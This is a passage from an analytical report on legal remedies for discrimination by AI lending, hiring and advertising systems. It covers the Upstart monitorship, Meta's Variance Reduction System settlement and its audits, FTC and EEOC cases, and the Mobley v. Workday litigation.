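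In December 2020 Upstart, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed to let a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, test the model and publish reports. Before testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and started grouping them by graduates' average income. It adjusted the figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial minority would, on average, equal other colleges.

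The monitor found no evidence that any single input was standing in for race, sex or age, though its method couldn't detect combinations of inputs that did so. It also found that the approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90% of the rate for white applicants. It treated any ratio below 0.90 as a reason to search for alternatives, a stricter standard than the four-fifths rule.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) reports that the monitor searched many combinations of inputs and training settings and concentrated on two candidate models. The table compares each with Upstart's existing model.

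| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Loans accepted by applicants | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both models raised approval ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants, and Model 4 brought every tested group to at least 0.90. But the monitor thought Model 4 lost too much accuracy. It would probably have recommended Model 2, which predicted defaults as well as the existing model did. Model 2 was less accurate only on Upstart's broader measure, which also covers the risk that borrowers repay early. Upstart replaced the existing model before the monitor finished testing it, so the monitor recommended that Upstart apply the same search and standard to future versions.

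Upstart adopted most of the recommendations. It improved the disparity tests it ran before each update, used the 0.90 threshold, and limited the detail in some inputs that could reveal an applicant's age. But it rejected the monitor's standard for deciding when an alternative was accurate enough, so the monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement on when Upstart would have to adopt a fairer model.

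The monitor and Upstart disagreed partly about statistics. A model's error varies with the data used to test it. The monitor estimated that the existing model's average error would fall within 10 points of the reported figure about 68% of the time, and proposed accepting any fairer model whose average error was inside that range. Upstart compared the two models on the same data to see whether one was reliably worse.

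If two runners raced on the same windy days and one always finished two seconds behind the other, Upstart would call that runner slower. The monitor would ask whether two seconds matter when the wind changes both runners' times by ten.

Upstart's method was better at detecting a difference in accuracy. But a real difference can be too small to matter, and with enough data a company could find one in almost any alternative. The monitor's standard has a weakness too, because its range depends on the number of test runs, which doesn't affect how much an error of a given size would cost the banks. With as many runs as Upstart used, the range would have shrunk to about 5 points, and Model 2 would only just have passed.

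Later data gave the monitor some support. In a separate experiment, a fairer model was 8.9 points worse than a baseline model on loans from the same period as the training data, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the following quarter. This wasn't an independent test, because the monitor had used some of the later data to decide which inputs to remove.

The profit estimates might have been a better basis for a decision than either side's range. They suggest a real cost to the banks and investors, even though Upstart would have earned more in fees. But the calculation assumed that the existing model predicted every loan correctly, which made any model that disagreed with it look worse. It also left out the profit from good borrowers whom the models would have rejected.

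The law didn't settle the matter either. Some courts require an "equally effective" alternative, while others require only one that serves the company's needs. Upstart said its business depended on investors who were very sensitive to accuracy. The monitor, Relman Colfax, accepted in its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), that a court might side with the company. But it warned that a firm demanding equal performance would "rarely if ever" adopt a fairer model. Engineers have already tuned the existing model to score well on the chosen measure, so alternatives usually score a little worse.

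Upstart said its own method of finding alternatives could substantially reduce the disparities, but the monitor never verified this. Citing operating costs, the company planned to use its newest search method mainly when a ratio fell below 0.80. Upstart was unusually open in agreeing to the monitorship, but no court or regulator backed the monitor's recommendations, so the company could decline the most expensive one.

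### *Ricci* and the risk of correcting a system

An employer can also be sued for correcting a disparity. New Haven gave promotion exams to 118 firefighters, and white candidates passed at much higher rates than Black and Hispanic candidates. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. A mostly white group of firefighters sued, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results was intentional discrimination.

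The Court would have allowed the city to discard the results if it had strong evidence that it would lose a disparate impact case. The city lacked that evidence partly because it couldn't point to an equally valid, less discriminatory exam that it had refused to use. An employer that has searched properly and found an equally valid, less discriminatory model should be in a stronger position than New Haven was.

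Many lenders are more cautious than that. Black and colleagues found that firms often kept data on race away from the people who built their models, fearing claims of disparate treatment. Some modelers learned only that their model had failed a test and had to be changed. One lender gave its modelers a tool that estimated bias but limited how often they could use it, so they couldn't work out applicants' race through repeated trials. These precautions make repair slower and more expensive. Black and colleagues think many firms overestimate the legal risk, but a firm's lawyers may reasonably prefer not to test that in court.

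*Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a chapter published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2025, argues that *Ricci* should not stop firms from correcting AI systems. It suggests two narrow readings. Under the first, a firm may consider race while it designs and tests a system, but not after it sees real applicants' results. Under the second, a firm may also change a system already in use, as long as the change affects only future applicants. The New Haven firefighters had already taken their exam and expected the results to count, but future applicants have no such claim to be judged by the current model. Meta accepted this kind of change when it agreed to add a correcting layer to its housing advertisements.

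The chapter also surveyed 75 state and federal bills and found that about 82% of those aimed at AI discrimination regulated systems' outputs, for example by requiring bias tests. It concludes that the law should allow corrections to both human and automated decisions, instead of making an exception for AI. The survey is good evidence of what legislators want, but it may not persuade judges about what the Constitution allows. The argument about future applicants is stronger and suits software well, because a vendor can correct the next version without revoking anyone's job offer.

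The Justice Department takes nearly the opposite view. In a June 2026 opinion on the EEOC's guidelines, it argues that liability based on effects alone pushes employers to make decisions by race, as Knappenberger (2026) reports in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*. Under the department's test, a practice is unlawful only if it reflects "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination." Employers would only have to show that the practice was rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and workers would have to find an equally effective alternative. Duke Power's vice president thought tests would generally improve the workforce, and that reason might have satisfied the business part of the standard.

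The concern behind the opinion has some basis. A vendor that picks one of 60 models because it advances more Black applicants has let race influence its choice, even if the model never sees anyone's race. Defenders of this choice can answer that every applicant still faces the same model and the same cutoff, and that a vendor choosing for accuracy alone would also favor some groups over others, without checking which. This answer seems stronger when the models are equally accurate, because the vendor then has no business reason to prefer the one with the larger disparity.

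### The federal retreat and the states

An executive order of April 23, 2025 told federal agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws and rules that include disparate impact liability, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement* (2026). Later that year the EEOC told its staff to close pending charges that rested only on disparate impact. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that by October 2026 the agency had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines. Withdrawal would remove the clearest federal instruction that employers look for alternatives. Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance* reported that the agency also revoked its guidance on the use of arrest and conviction records that month.

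In April 2026 the CFPB removed disparate impact from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective July 21. The regulation had recognized the doctrine since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center. The agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposing the rule, but adopted it as proposed (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*). It had already stopped using disparate impact in examinations and enforcement, and was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026).

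The loss of the examinations may matter more than the rule change. If lenders searched for alternatives mainly because examiners asked to see the results, many will probably search less now. The interviews predate these changes, so they can't confirm this.

The agencies can't repeal the statutes, however, so workers can still sue under Title VII. Lenders also remain liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, as Mondaq, a legal news site, warned when the CFPB rule came out.

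Some states have kept enforcing the doctrine or extended it to AI. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over claims that its AI model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the state faulted Earnest for not testing the model for disparate impact, and the company agreed to do so in future. California's employment rules on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, cover disparate impact and let courts consider whether an employer tested for bias. Illinois's AI amendments also cover unintended discriminatory effects, unlike the Texas law.

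Several states also divide these duties between vendor and deployer. A vendor that sells one model nationwide has some reason to meet the strictest state's standard everywhere, since maintaining separate versions would be expensive. But state officials would have to ask for evidence of the search for a less discriminatory model, as federal examiners once did, and judge whether the firm had good reasons for rejecting a fairer one.

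## Court-ordered repairs and independent monitors

Upstart's monitor could only recommend changes, but a judge can enforce the changes required by a consent decree. The two sides negotiate the terms, which become a court order when the judge approves them. If the employer breaks them, the other side can return to the same judge instead of starting a new lawsuit. The judge can then extend the decree, compel the employer to comply or fine it for contempt. Most of the EEOC cases that Knight and colleagues followed ended in consent decrees.

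In a typical decree, the employer pays the people it harmed and agrees to stop the disputed practice. It usually adopts new practices too, such as advertising every vacancy or validating a test. Some decrees set numerical goals for hiring or promotion. The employer must report its progress, sometimes to an independent monitor, until the decree ends on a fixed date, often two to five years later.

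Reports and monitors give an employer more reason to repair a flaw because they raise its chance of getting caught again. An employer that has paid damages has little reason to make the repair if that chance is still 2% a year. Suppose a monitor raises it to 50% and a second violation would cost $20 million. The $4 million repair is then worth making even if the decree has only a year left. Once the decree ends, the chance of getting caught falls again, so the repair may not last if it is easy to undo and expensive to keep.

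### Which terms changed workforces

*Mandating Change* (Hirsh and Cha, 2017) compared the policy changes that courts required in about 500 high-profile discrimination suits resolved between 1996 and 2008. White women, Black women and Black men gained access to management when the employer had to follow specific recruitment, hiring or promotion plans and submit to monitoring. Policies meant to reduce bias helped only white women. Policies meant to make workers more aware of their rights were followed by declines in managerial diversity, much as grievance procedures were in Dobbin and Kalev's studies. The largest payouts didn't increase diversity and sometimes reduced it.

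The result for plans and monitoring is the most useful one for drafting a decree, but it has a weakness. Employers negotiate most of these terms, and an employer that already planned to change would object less to a monitor. The monitor would then get credit for changes the employer would have made anyway.

Levit (2008), in *Megacases, Diversity, and the Elusive Goal of Workplace Reform*, examined several major decrees, including those at Texaco, Home Depot and Coca-Cola. She concluded that success depended heavily on the company accepting that a diverse workplace was desirable and making specific people accountable for achieving it. Levit thinks successful models exist. But if a decree depends on the company's willingness, it will work worst at the companies that most need one. Selmi, who also studied Texaco and Home Depot, doubted that their workers had gained much.

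The sums paid can also make these cases look more punishing than they were. Publix, a supermarket chain, paid $81.5 million in 1997 to settle claims by 150,000 women, or about $540 each before any legal fees.

### Police hiring orders

Police departments provide the best evidence on what happens after a court order ends. In 1972 a federal judge found that Alabama's state police had never employed a Black trooper and ordered the department to hire one Black trooper for every white trooper it hired until a quarter of the force was Black. The department complied slowly and promoted almost nobody it had hired under the order. It twice agreed to develop a fair promotion procedure but didn't produce one.

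In 1983 the judge therefore ordered that half of all promotions to corporal go to qualified Black troopers. The requirement would end when the rank was 25% Black or when the department had a promotion procedure that didn't disadvantage Black candidates. The department promoted eight Black and eight white troopers and had a new procedure within about a year, so the judge suspended the quota. The Supreme Court upheld his order by five votes to four in *United States v. Paradise* (1987). The quota worked like a daily fine, since the department could end it by fixing the underlying problem.

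Justin McCrary (2007) studied the effect of court-ordered hiring quotas by comparing large cities' police departments before and after they were sued. His best estimate was that the quotas raised the Black share of newly hired officers by 14 percentage points. City crime rates didn't appear to change.

In *Does Temporary Affirmative Action Produce Persistent Effects?* (2012), Amalia Miller and Carmit Segal studied whether the effects of court-imposed affirmative action plans in police departments lasted after the plans ended. Courts imposed and ended the plans at different times in different places, so the researchers could separate the plans' effects from national trends. The plans raised the Black share of police employment by 4.5 to 6.2 percentage points, and those gains hadn't eroded 15 years after the plans ended. Women made only small gains, mostly where the plan specifically covered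 them.

Part of this persistence comes from officers staying in their jobs after the quota ends. Suppose a department of 1,000 officers hires 50 a year, and a ten-year quota adds 14 points to the Black share of those hires. That makes 70 more Black officers, or 7% of the force. Most of them will still be there a decade later, even if the department returns to its old hiring methods the day the quota ends. Miller and Segal found that Black employment grew more slowly in departments whose plans had ended than in those whose plans continued, so some departments had probably not changed how they hired.

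### The case against Meta's housing advertisements

The fullest AI parallel to these decrees is a settlement over housing advertisements on Facebook. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, in its first case against algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. The department's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* describes three complaints, and the settlement dealt with each differently.

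The first was that Meta let advertisers use traits such as race and sex to choose who could see a housing ad. Meta agreed not to offer housing advertisers any option that describes or relates to a protected trait, and to tell the government before adding new options.

The second concerned Special Ad Audience, a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. Meta agreed to stop using it for housing ads by the end of 2022. Meta had already changed its audience tools under a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, but an outside audit found that the changed tools still produced skewed audiences, according to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025).

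The government's third allegation was that Meta's algorithms showed ads to some groups more than others, even when an advertiser targeted everyone. Ads for homes in mostly Black areas allegedly went disproportionately to Black users, and ads for homes in mostly white areas to white users. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* notes that Meta could have stopped using these algorithms, told users about them, or removed race from the training data. Meta instead agreed to build a correcting layer, the Variance Reduction System (VRS). If the government judged the new system inadequate, the settlement would end and the lawsuit would go ahead.

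Meta also paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the act and roughly what it earned in half a minute that year. The penalty was too small to explain why Meta built the system. The threat of a trial and the publicity it would bring probably mattered more.

### How the Variance Reduction System works

The system compares two groups of people. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta in the past 30 days. The actual audience is the people who were shown this particular ad. Meta measures both in impressions, where one impression is one showing of an ad to one person, and calculates

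variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |share of eligible impressions − share of actual impressions|

Suppose an eligible audience is 20% Black, 20% Hispanic, 50% white and 10% other, but the ad's impressions are 32% Black, 20% Hispanic, 40% white and 8% other. The differences are 12, 0, 10 and 2 percentage points. Half their sum, 12%, is the share of impressions that would have to move from one group to another for the two audiences to match.

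Before showing a user an ad, Meta runs an automatic auction among the ads aimed at that user. Each ad's score is the advertiser's bid times the estimated chance that the user will respond, plus a score for the ad's quality. If a housing ad has a bid of 10, an estimated response rate of 2% and a quality score of 0.05, it scores 0.25 and loses to a rival with 0.28. The VRS can multiply the bid. With a multiplier of 1.2, for example, the housing ad scores 0.29 and wins.

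*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), Meta's own account of the system, explains how it determines when to raise a bid. A model takes in the direction of the ad's current imbalance and a numerical summary of the user, then outputs whether to adjust the bid. It doesn't receive the user's race or sex, so it can reduce the imbalance only if the summary carries some information about those traits. The repair therefore depends on the same kind of indirect signal that can cause bias.

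Meta doesn't ask users their race, so to measure variance it estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes. It adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy.

### The targets and the outside reviewer

In January 2023 the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) and Meta gave the judge a schedule of coverage targets. Coverage is the share of housing ads whose variance stays below a threshold. The targets rose in three steps during 2023 and then stayed fixed. The consulting firm Guidehouse checked the results every four months. The table covers ads with more than 1,000 impressions and draws on Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023, 2024).

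| Measure | First target | Result, January–April 2023 | Final target | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex of 10% or less | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Variance by sex of 5% or less | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Variance by race of 10% or less | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Variance by race of 5% or less | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat every target in both periods, and in the first four months it passed three of the four targets set for August. The targets may have been easy. Meta (2023) said it had spent more than a year developing the system with the government, so both sides probably knew roughly what it could achieve before they agreed on the numbers. Still, coverage improved on all four measures, and firms are more likely to agree to targets they can reach.

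Meta proposed and paid Guidehouse, although the Justice Department had to consent. Guidehouse recalculated coverage from totals that Meta supplied and got the same figures as Meta. That confirmed the arithmetic but couldn't show that the totals were right. Guidehouse also ran invented data through Meta's process, which was a better test. The privacy noise made Meta's results look worse on average, lowering measured coverage at the 5% threshold from 54.2% to 32.9% in the invented data. This makes it less likely that Meta was using the noise to hide a failure.

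Formally, the reviewer, Guidehouse, was entitled to any information from Meta necessary to verify compliance, and the judge could settle disputes about what that included. But Guidehouse's job was to verify the agreed measures, and nobody had asked it to check whether more people were seeing housing ads.

### What an independent test found

Imana and colleagues tested the system with only the access any advertiser has. They ran each ad twice, once labeled as a housing ad, which turns the VRS on, and once without the label. Advertisers have to label real housing ads, so the researchers used ads for other things, including golf and a hair product, that they expected Meta to deliver unevenly. They ran 36 pairs, spending $20 on each ad.

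Variance by race was above 10% without Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) in all 18 pairs where it was measured, but with the VRS it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex was already below 5% without the VRS in 15 of 18 pairs, so Meta might have achieved some of the coverage it reported for sex without the system.

The researchers couldn't see Meta's baseline and had to estimate it from the ads that ran with the VRS, so those ads may look closer to the baseline than they were. But with the VRS, very different ads reached similar audiences, which is hard to explain unless the system was working.

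On average, ads with the VRS reached 9.8% fewer people, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. In four of six comparisons using the hair product ad, both groups saw less of the ad. Similarly, estate agents in Ghent narrowed the gap by inviting fewer applicants with Belgian names. Advertisers bore the extra cost of the VRS, so Meta had little reason to look for a cheaper method. When Imana and colleagues instead divided an ad's budget between groups, the ad reached more people in every group than it did with the VRS, at a lower cost.

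The targets also left room for evasion. Upturn (2025), a nonprofit that studies technology and civil rights, points out that an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have zero variance. Every ad above the minimum size also counts equally, so Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving out the largest 19% of ads. Imana and colleagues calculated that the largest 19% would account for 79% of all impressions in a sample of 32,867 political ads. There is no evidence that Meta did this, but the reviewer could have checked by reporting coverage separately for large and small ads.

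Meta voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit ads, which the settlement didn't cover, but without binding targets. When Imana and colleagues labeled the hair product ad as a housing ad, 43% to 44% of its impressions went to Black users. With a job or credit label, the figure was 55% to 60%, close to the 60% to 65% they got without the VRS. They tested only one ad, repeated on three audiences, so the result may not hold for job ads in general. But Meta said it was using the same system for all three types of ads, and the result suggests that it applied the system much more strictly to housing ads, where a court could enforce targets.

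### After the settlement's term

Under the schedule filed in 2023, the settlement ended on June 27, 2026, along with Meta's duty to run the VRS, meet the targets and pay a reviewer. The U.S. Department of Justice's summary of the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports from Guidehouse. They cover the period up to August 2024, less than half the time the targets were in force.

The department seems unlikely to seek new targets. In the month the term ended, its lawyers declared the EEOC's reading of disparate impact unconstitutional.

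Meta's repair is also easier to reverse than a police department's. Officers hired under a quota stay for years, but the VRS only adjusts bids in each auction. The underlying predictions can be as skewed as before, so if Meta switched off or weakened the system, the old pattern could return the same day. The results for job and credit ads show what a weaker version might look like.

The main test cost $1,440, for 72 ads at $20 each, so repeating it would be fairly cheap. Anyone with an advertising account could do so now, again running non-housing ads with and without the housing label. A future settlement could require such tests for several years after the monitor leaves.

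### Shorter cases and what they repaired

Other cases over AI systems have ended in simpler remedies. Three of the four cases in the table involved discrimination or unequal error rates. The fourth, against the photo app Everalbum, concerned how the company obtained its training data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, brought the cases against Everalbum and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

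| Case | Flaw alleged | Remedy | Verification | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iTutorGroup (2023) | Software rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over | $365,000, plus new policies and training if it hires in the US again | Monitoring by the EEOC | Five years |
| SafeRent (2024) | Tenant scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants with housing vouchers | $2.275 million, and no score for voucher holders unless validated | Outside validation of any new score | Five years |
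| Rite Aid (2023) | Face recognition wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters | Ban on using it for surveillance, and deletion of images and models | Compliance reports to the FTC | Five years for the ban |
| Everalbum (2021) | Face recognition models built from users' photos without proper consent | Deletion of the models | Sworn statement to the FTC | One-time deletion |

Unlike Meta's, none of these four remedies sets a numerical result for the people affected. iTutorGroup's consists mostly of a payment and a promise of better procedures. The flaw was an explicit age cutoff, which an engineer could delete, unlike a preference a model has learned. It was also easy to detect. A rejected applicant reapplied with a more recent date of birth and got an interview. But the company had stopped hiring tutors in the United States by the time it settled, so the new procedures might never apply to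 anyone.

SafeRent, which screens tenants for landlords, agreed to withhold its score from decisions about applicants with housing vouchers unless the score has been validated. Withholding the score doesn't guarantee these applicants an apartment, because landlords can still read the credit records behind it and reach the same decision themselves. The exception for validated scores is better designed because, like the quota on promotions in Alabama, it lets the defendant escape a restriction by showing that it has fixed the problem.

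A ban avoids arguments over measurement, since an inspector only has to check whether the company is using the system. But the company also loses whatever the system did well. Rite Aid lost little from its ban because it had stopped using face recognition in 2020, three years before the order, and closed its last stores in 2025.

An order to delete a model can be a much heavier penalty than a fine. The company loses what it spent on training, so the loss rises with the model's value, and legal caps on damages don't limit it. The FTC has used deletion mainly against companies that collected data improperly, including the maker of a weight-loss app that gathered children's information. Deleting a biased hiring model would remove the flaw at once, but a replacement trained on similar data could have the same flaw, so the order would also need to require the company to test any replacement before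 using it.

The dollar amount of a settlement is also a poor guide to how much of a system it changes. In August 2026 Meta settled with 29 states that accused its platforms of harming and addicting children. Meta will change Facebook and Instagram and could pay as much as $17.1 billion, according to Deese (2026), in *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*. That maximum is almost 150,000 times the penalty in the housing case. But the Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group, objects in *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* that the agreement changes features and leaves alone the underlying system that produced them. The much smaller housing settlement at least required Meta to change how its algorithms delivered ads, and gave outsiders a number to check.

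## Liability when one company builds the system and another uses it

Meta both built and ran its advertising system, so a settlement with one company could change who saw the ads. Hiring software usually involves two companies, a vendor that builds it and an employer that uses it. The employer is the obvious one to sue because it rejects the applicant, but it can't retrain a model it leases. The vendor can, but it can argue that it never rejected anyone. In *Griggs*, the workers sued Duke Power and not the publishers of the two tests it used, so the publishers didn't have to change anything.

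### One repair and 1,000 customers

Suppose 1,000 employers use the same résumé screen, and repairing it would cost $4 million. Each employer will use the screen for five more years, with a 0.2% chance each year of having to pay $2 million because of the flaw. Each employer's expected cost is therefore 0.002 × $2 million × 5, or $20,000. The total for all 1,000 employers is $20 million, five times the cost of the repair, but no employer would spend $4 million to avoid an expected cost of $20,000. If only employers are liable, the vendor loses money from the flaw only if customers leave.

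If customers knew about the flaw and could tell that the vendor had fixed it, the vendor could repair the screen, charge each customer $5,000 more and collect $5 million. Every customer would still come out $15,000 ahead. But an employer sees only its own applicants, often too few to reveal a disparity, and it may have legal reasons not to look for one. The employer could also stop using the screen, but it has little reason to if the screen saves more than $20,000 of recruiters' time.

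Repair becomes worthwhile for a liable vendor once it bears more than a fifth of the $20 million. Much therefore depends on whether applicants can sue the vendor at all.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023 but did not sue the employers that had rejected him. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process job applications. Mobley said he had applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used it and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that nobody had read his application.

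Federal law bars discrimination by employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was neither. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley revise it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. That July she allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed. The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent, and under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), a vendor can become an agent if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had offered no facts suggesting that Workday intended to discriminate.

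Lin worried that without this rule, nobody would be responsible for some discrimination. She asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that sold a tool it knew rejected graduates of historically Black colleges and didn't tell the employers. The lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that apparently nobody would be liable unless the vendor counted as an agent.

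Lin also had to address an earlier appeals court ruling that individual supervisors aren't personally liable. That court had reasoned that an employer that pays for a supervisor's discrimination will quickly correct the supervisor. Lin saw no sign that Workday's customers had that much control over its tools. Her distinction fits the example of the 1,000 employers, none of which can make the vendor retrain its model.

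The ruling doesn't make every software company an agent. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over 40, the company that made the spreadsheet software has taken no part in the decision. In its defense, Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that customers keep full control, which would make the tools more like the spreadsheet.

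A similar defense has worked in housing. CoreLogic, which screened tenants for landlords, argued that housing discrimination law didn't apply to it because it wasn't a landlord, according to the ABA Journal's *Anti-discrimination laws are faltering in the face of artificial intelligence*. In 2023, after a trial, a district judge ruled for CoreLogic on the housing claims, largely because the landlord had chosen which criminal records counted against applicants. SafeRent, which calculated its own score, settled. Two cases don't establish a rule, but a vendor is probably safer when its customers choose the criteria than when it scores applicants with its own model.

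### California law and the claims that survived in 2026

Mobley and three other plaintiffs later added claims under California's employment discrimination law. Workday argued that this law didn't protect people in other states who applied for jobs outside California. On June 22, 2026, Lin refused to dismiss the claims because Workday had allegedly taken part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. Workday hadn't disputed that it designed and controlled the tools there, according to HR Dive. At a hearing a week earlier, Lin had warned Workday that its argument would subject it to the laws of all 50 states, Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported.

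The ruling also makes it easier to hold the vendor liable, because the plaintiffs don't have to win a case against each employer first. Maatman, Brown and Underwood write in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that, under California law, Workday is responsible for its own conduct as an agent, whether or not its customers are liable. In 2024 Lin had dismissed a claim that Workday helped its customers discriminate, partly because Mobley hadn't identified any customer that did so.

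She also let one plaintiff argue that the software screens out people with disabilities through indirect signs such as gaps in employment history, according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). A résumé screen that infers age from the length of a career has the same kind of flaw.

The federal age claim is less secure. Two federal appeals courts have held that the age discrimination statute allows disparate impact claims by employees but not by job applicants. Lin disagrees, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the question early, according to Law360. If a higher court sides with Workday, the claim will fail regardless of how the software treats older people.

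### Whether a shared model lets applicants sue together

In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court stopped about 1.5 million women from suing Walmart as a class over pay and promotions. Walmart left most of these decisions to local managers, and the majority found no common practice that could explain why each woman had lost out. But the Court said there would be a common question if, for example, an employer used a biased test on all its applicants, and a shared hiring model resembles such a test.

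Lin quoted this passage in May 2025, when she provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of a group. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) defined the group as people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 24, 2020, and whom its AI had evaluated but not recommended. Workday objected that its customers choose whether to use the AI features, and that the effects would vary from one employer to another. Lin answered that the group included only people whom the AI had evaluated, and that even a single company's discriminatory policy often has uneven effects across regions. In her view, the same body of evidence could establish for everyone in the group whether the AI disadvantages older applicants.

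Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called this a "low bar." Lin needed only plausible allegations, and the ruling's immediate effect was to notify people that they could join. In an ordinary class action for money, members are included unless they opt out, but a federal age case covers only those who opt in. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, and that hundreds of millions of people might qualify. A little over 15,000 people joined, which would be about 0.15% of those eligible even if only 10 million were.

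On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs also asked Lin to certify nationwide classes. They allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce old biases, according to the radio station Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), which relays a Reuters report in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. Workday disputes this.

Workday replied on November 10 with two filings, one opposing the new classes and the other asking Lin to break up the age group, whose members would then have to sue individually. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes Workday's arguments. More than 11,500 organizations use the software, and each decides which features to turn on and how to configure them. The plaintiffs challenge three features, which two companies built and trained on different data. Recruiters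 and managers at each employer decide whom to reject. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI evaluated the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people who joined.

The point about configuration is stronger against claims for money than against a demand for repair. If one feature gives older applicants lower scores wherever employers use it, a single trial could establish that. But whether an applicant lost a job because of the score depends on what the employer did with it, and a court would have to decide that separately for thousands of people. *Dukes* also made it harder to claim individual back pay in a class formed to seek a court order. But Lin noted that applicants can ask for an order stopping the practice without proving they were qualified for the job, and one such order could change the model for every customer. The three separate features give Workday a better argument,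 since a finding about one wouldn't settle the others, but Lin could form a separate class for each.

Workday also argues that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. We can't infer much from this. The plaintiffs say that employers using Workday's recruiting software received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, so most applications would fail with or without AI. A useful test would compare older and younger applicants' scores at the 112 employers. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained didn't include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

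### Evidence divided between the vendor and its customers

This gap in the evidence exists partly because Workday and its customers share responsibility for the data. Workday stores the applications, but its contracts bar it from looking at applicants' confidential information unless a court orders it to. On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data because Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that some of the customers had meanwhile told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday.

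Beeler also ruled that the plaintiffs couldn't see the data from Workday's own bias tests. Workday's lawyers had selected the data for the tests and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected them. Workday says publicly that it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they don't harm protected groups (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*), but neither applicants nor the public can check that statement against the results.

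Privilege makes testing safer for a company, because a report of a flaw is less likely to reach a jury. But Beeler relied partly on Workday's assurance that the tests served a legal rather than a business purpose. A company that wants the same protection therefore has a reason to keep its results from the engineers who could fix the model. Its lawyers can still recommend a repair, but the engineers may have to make it without knowing exactly what the tests found.

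The plaintiffs' lawyers caused some of the delay. In January 2026 Lin wrote that they appeared to have been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. They had received Workday's customer list in October but hadn't subpoenaed any of the customers, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026). Lin questioned whether they would commit enough resources to the case. A suit against a vendor may require records from hundreds of companies instead of one employer, and few of the firms that represent workers can afford that.

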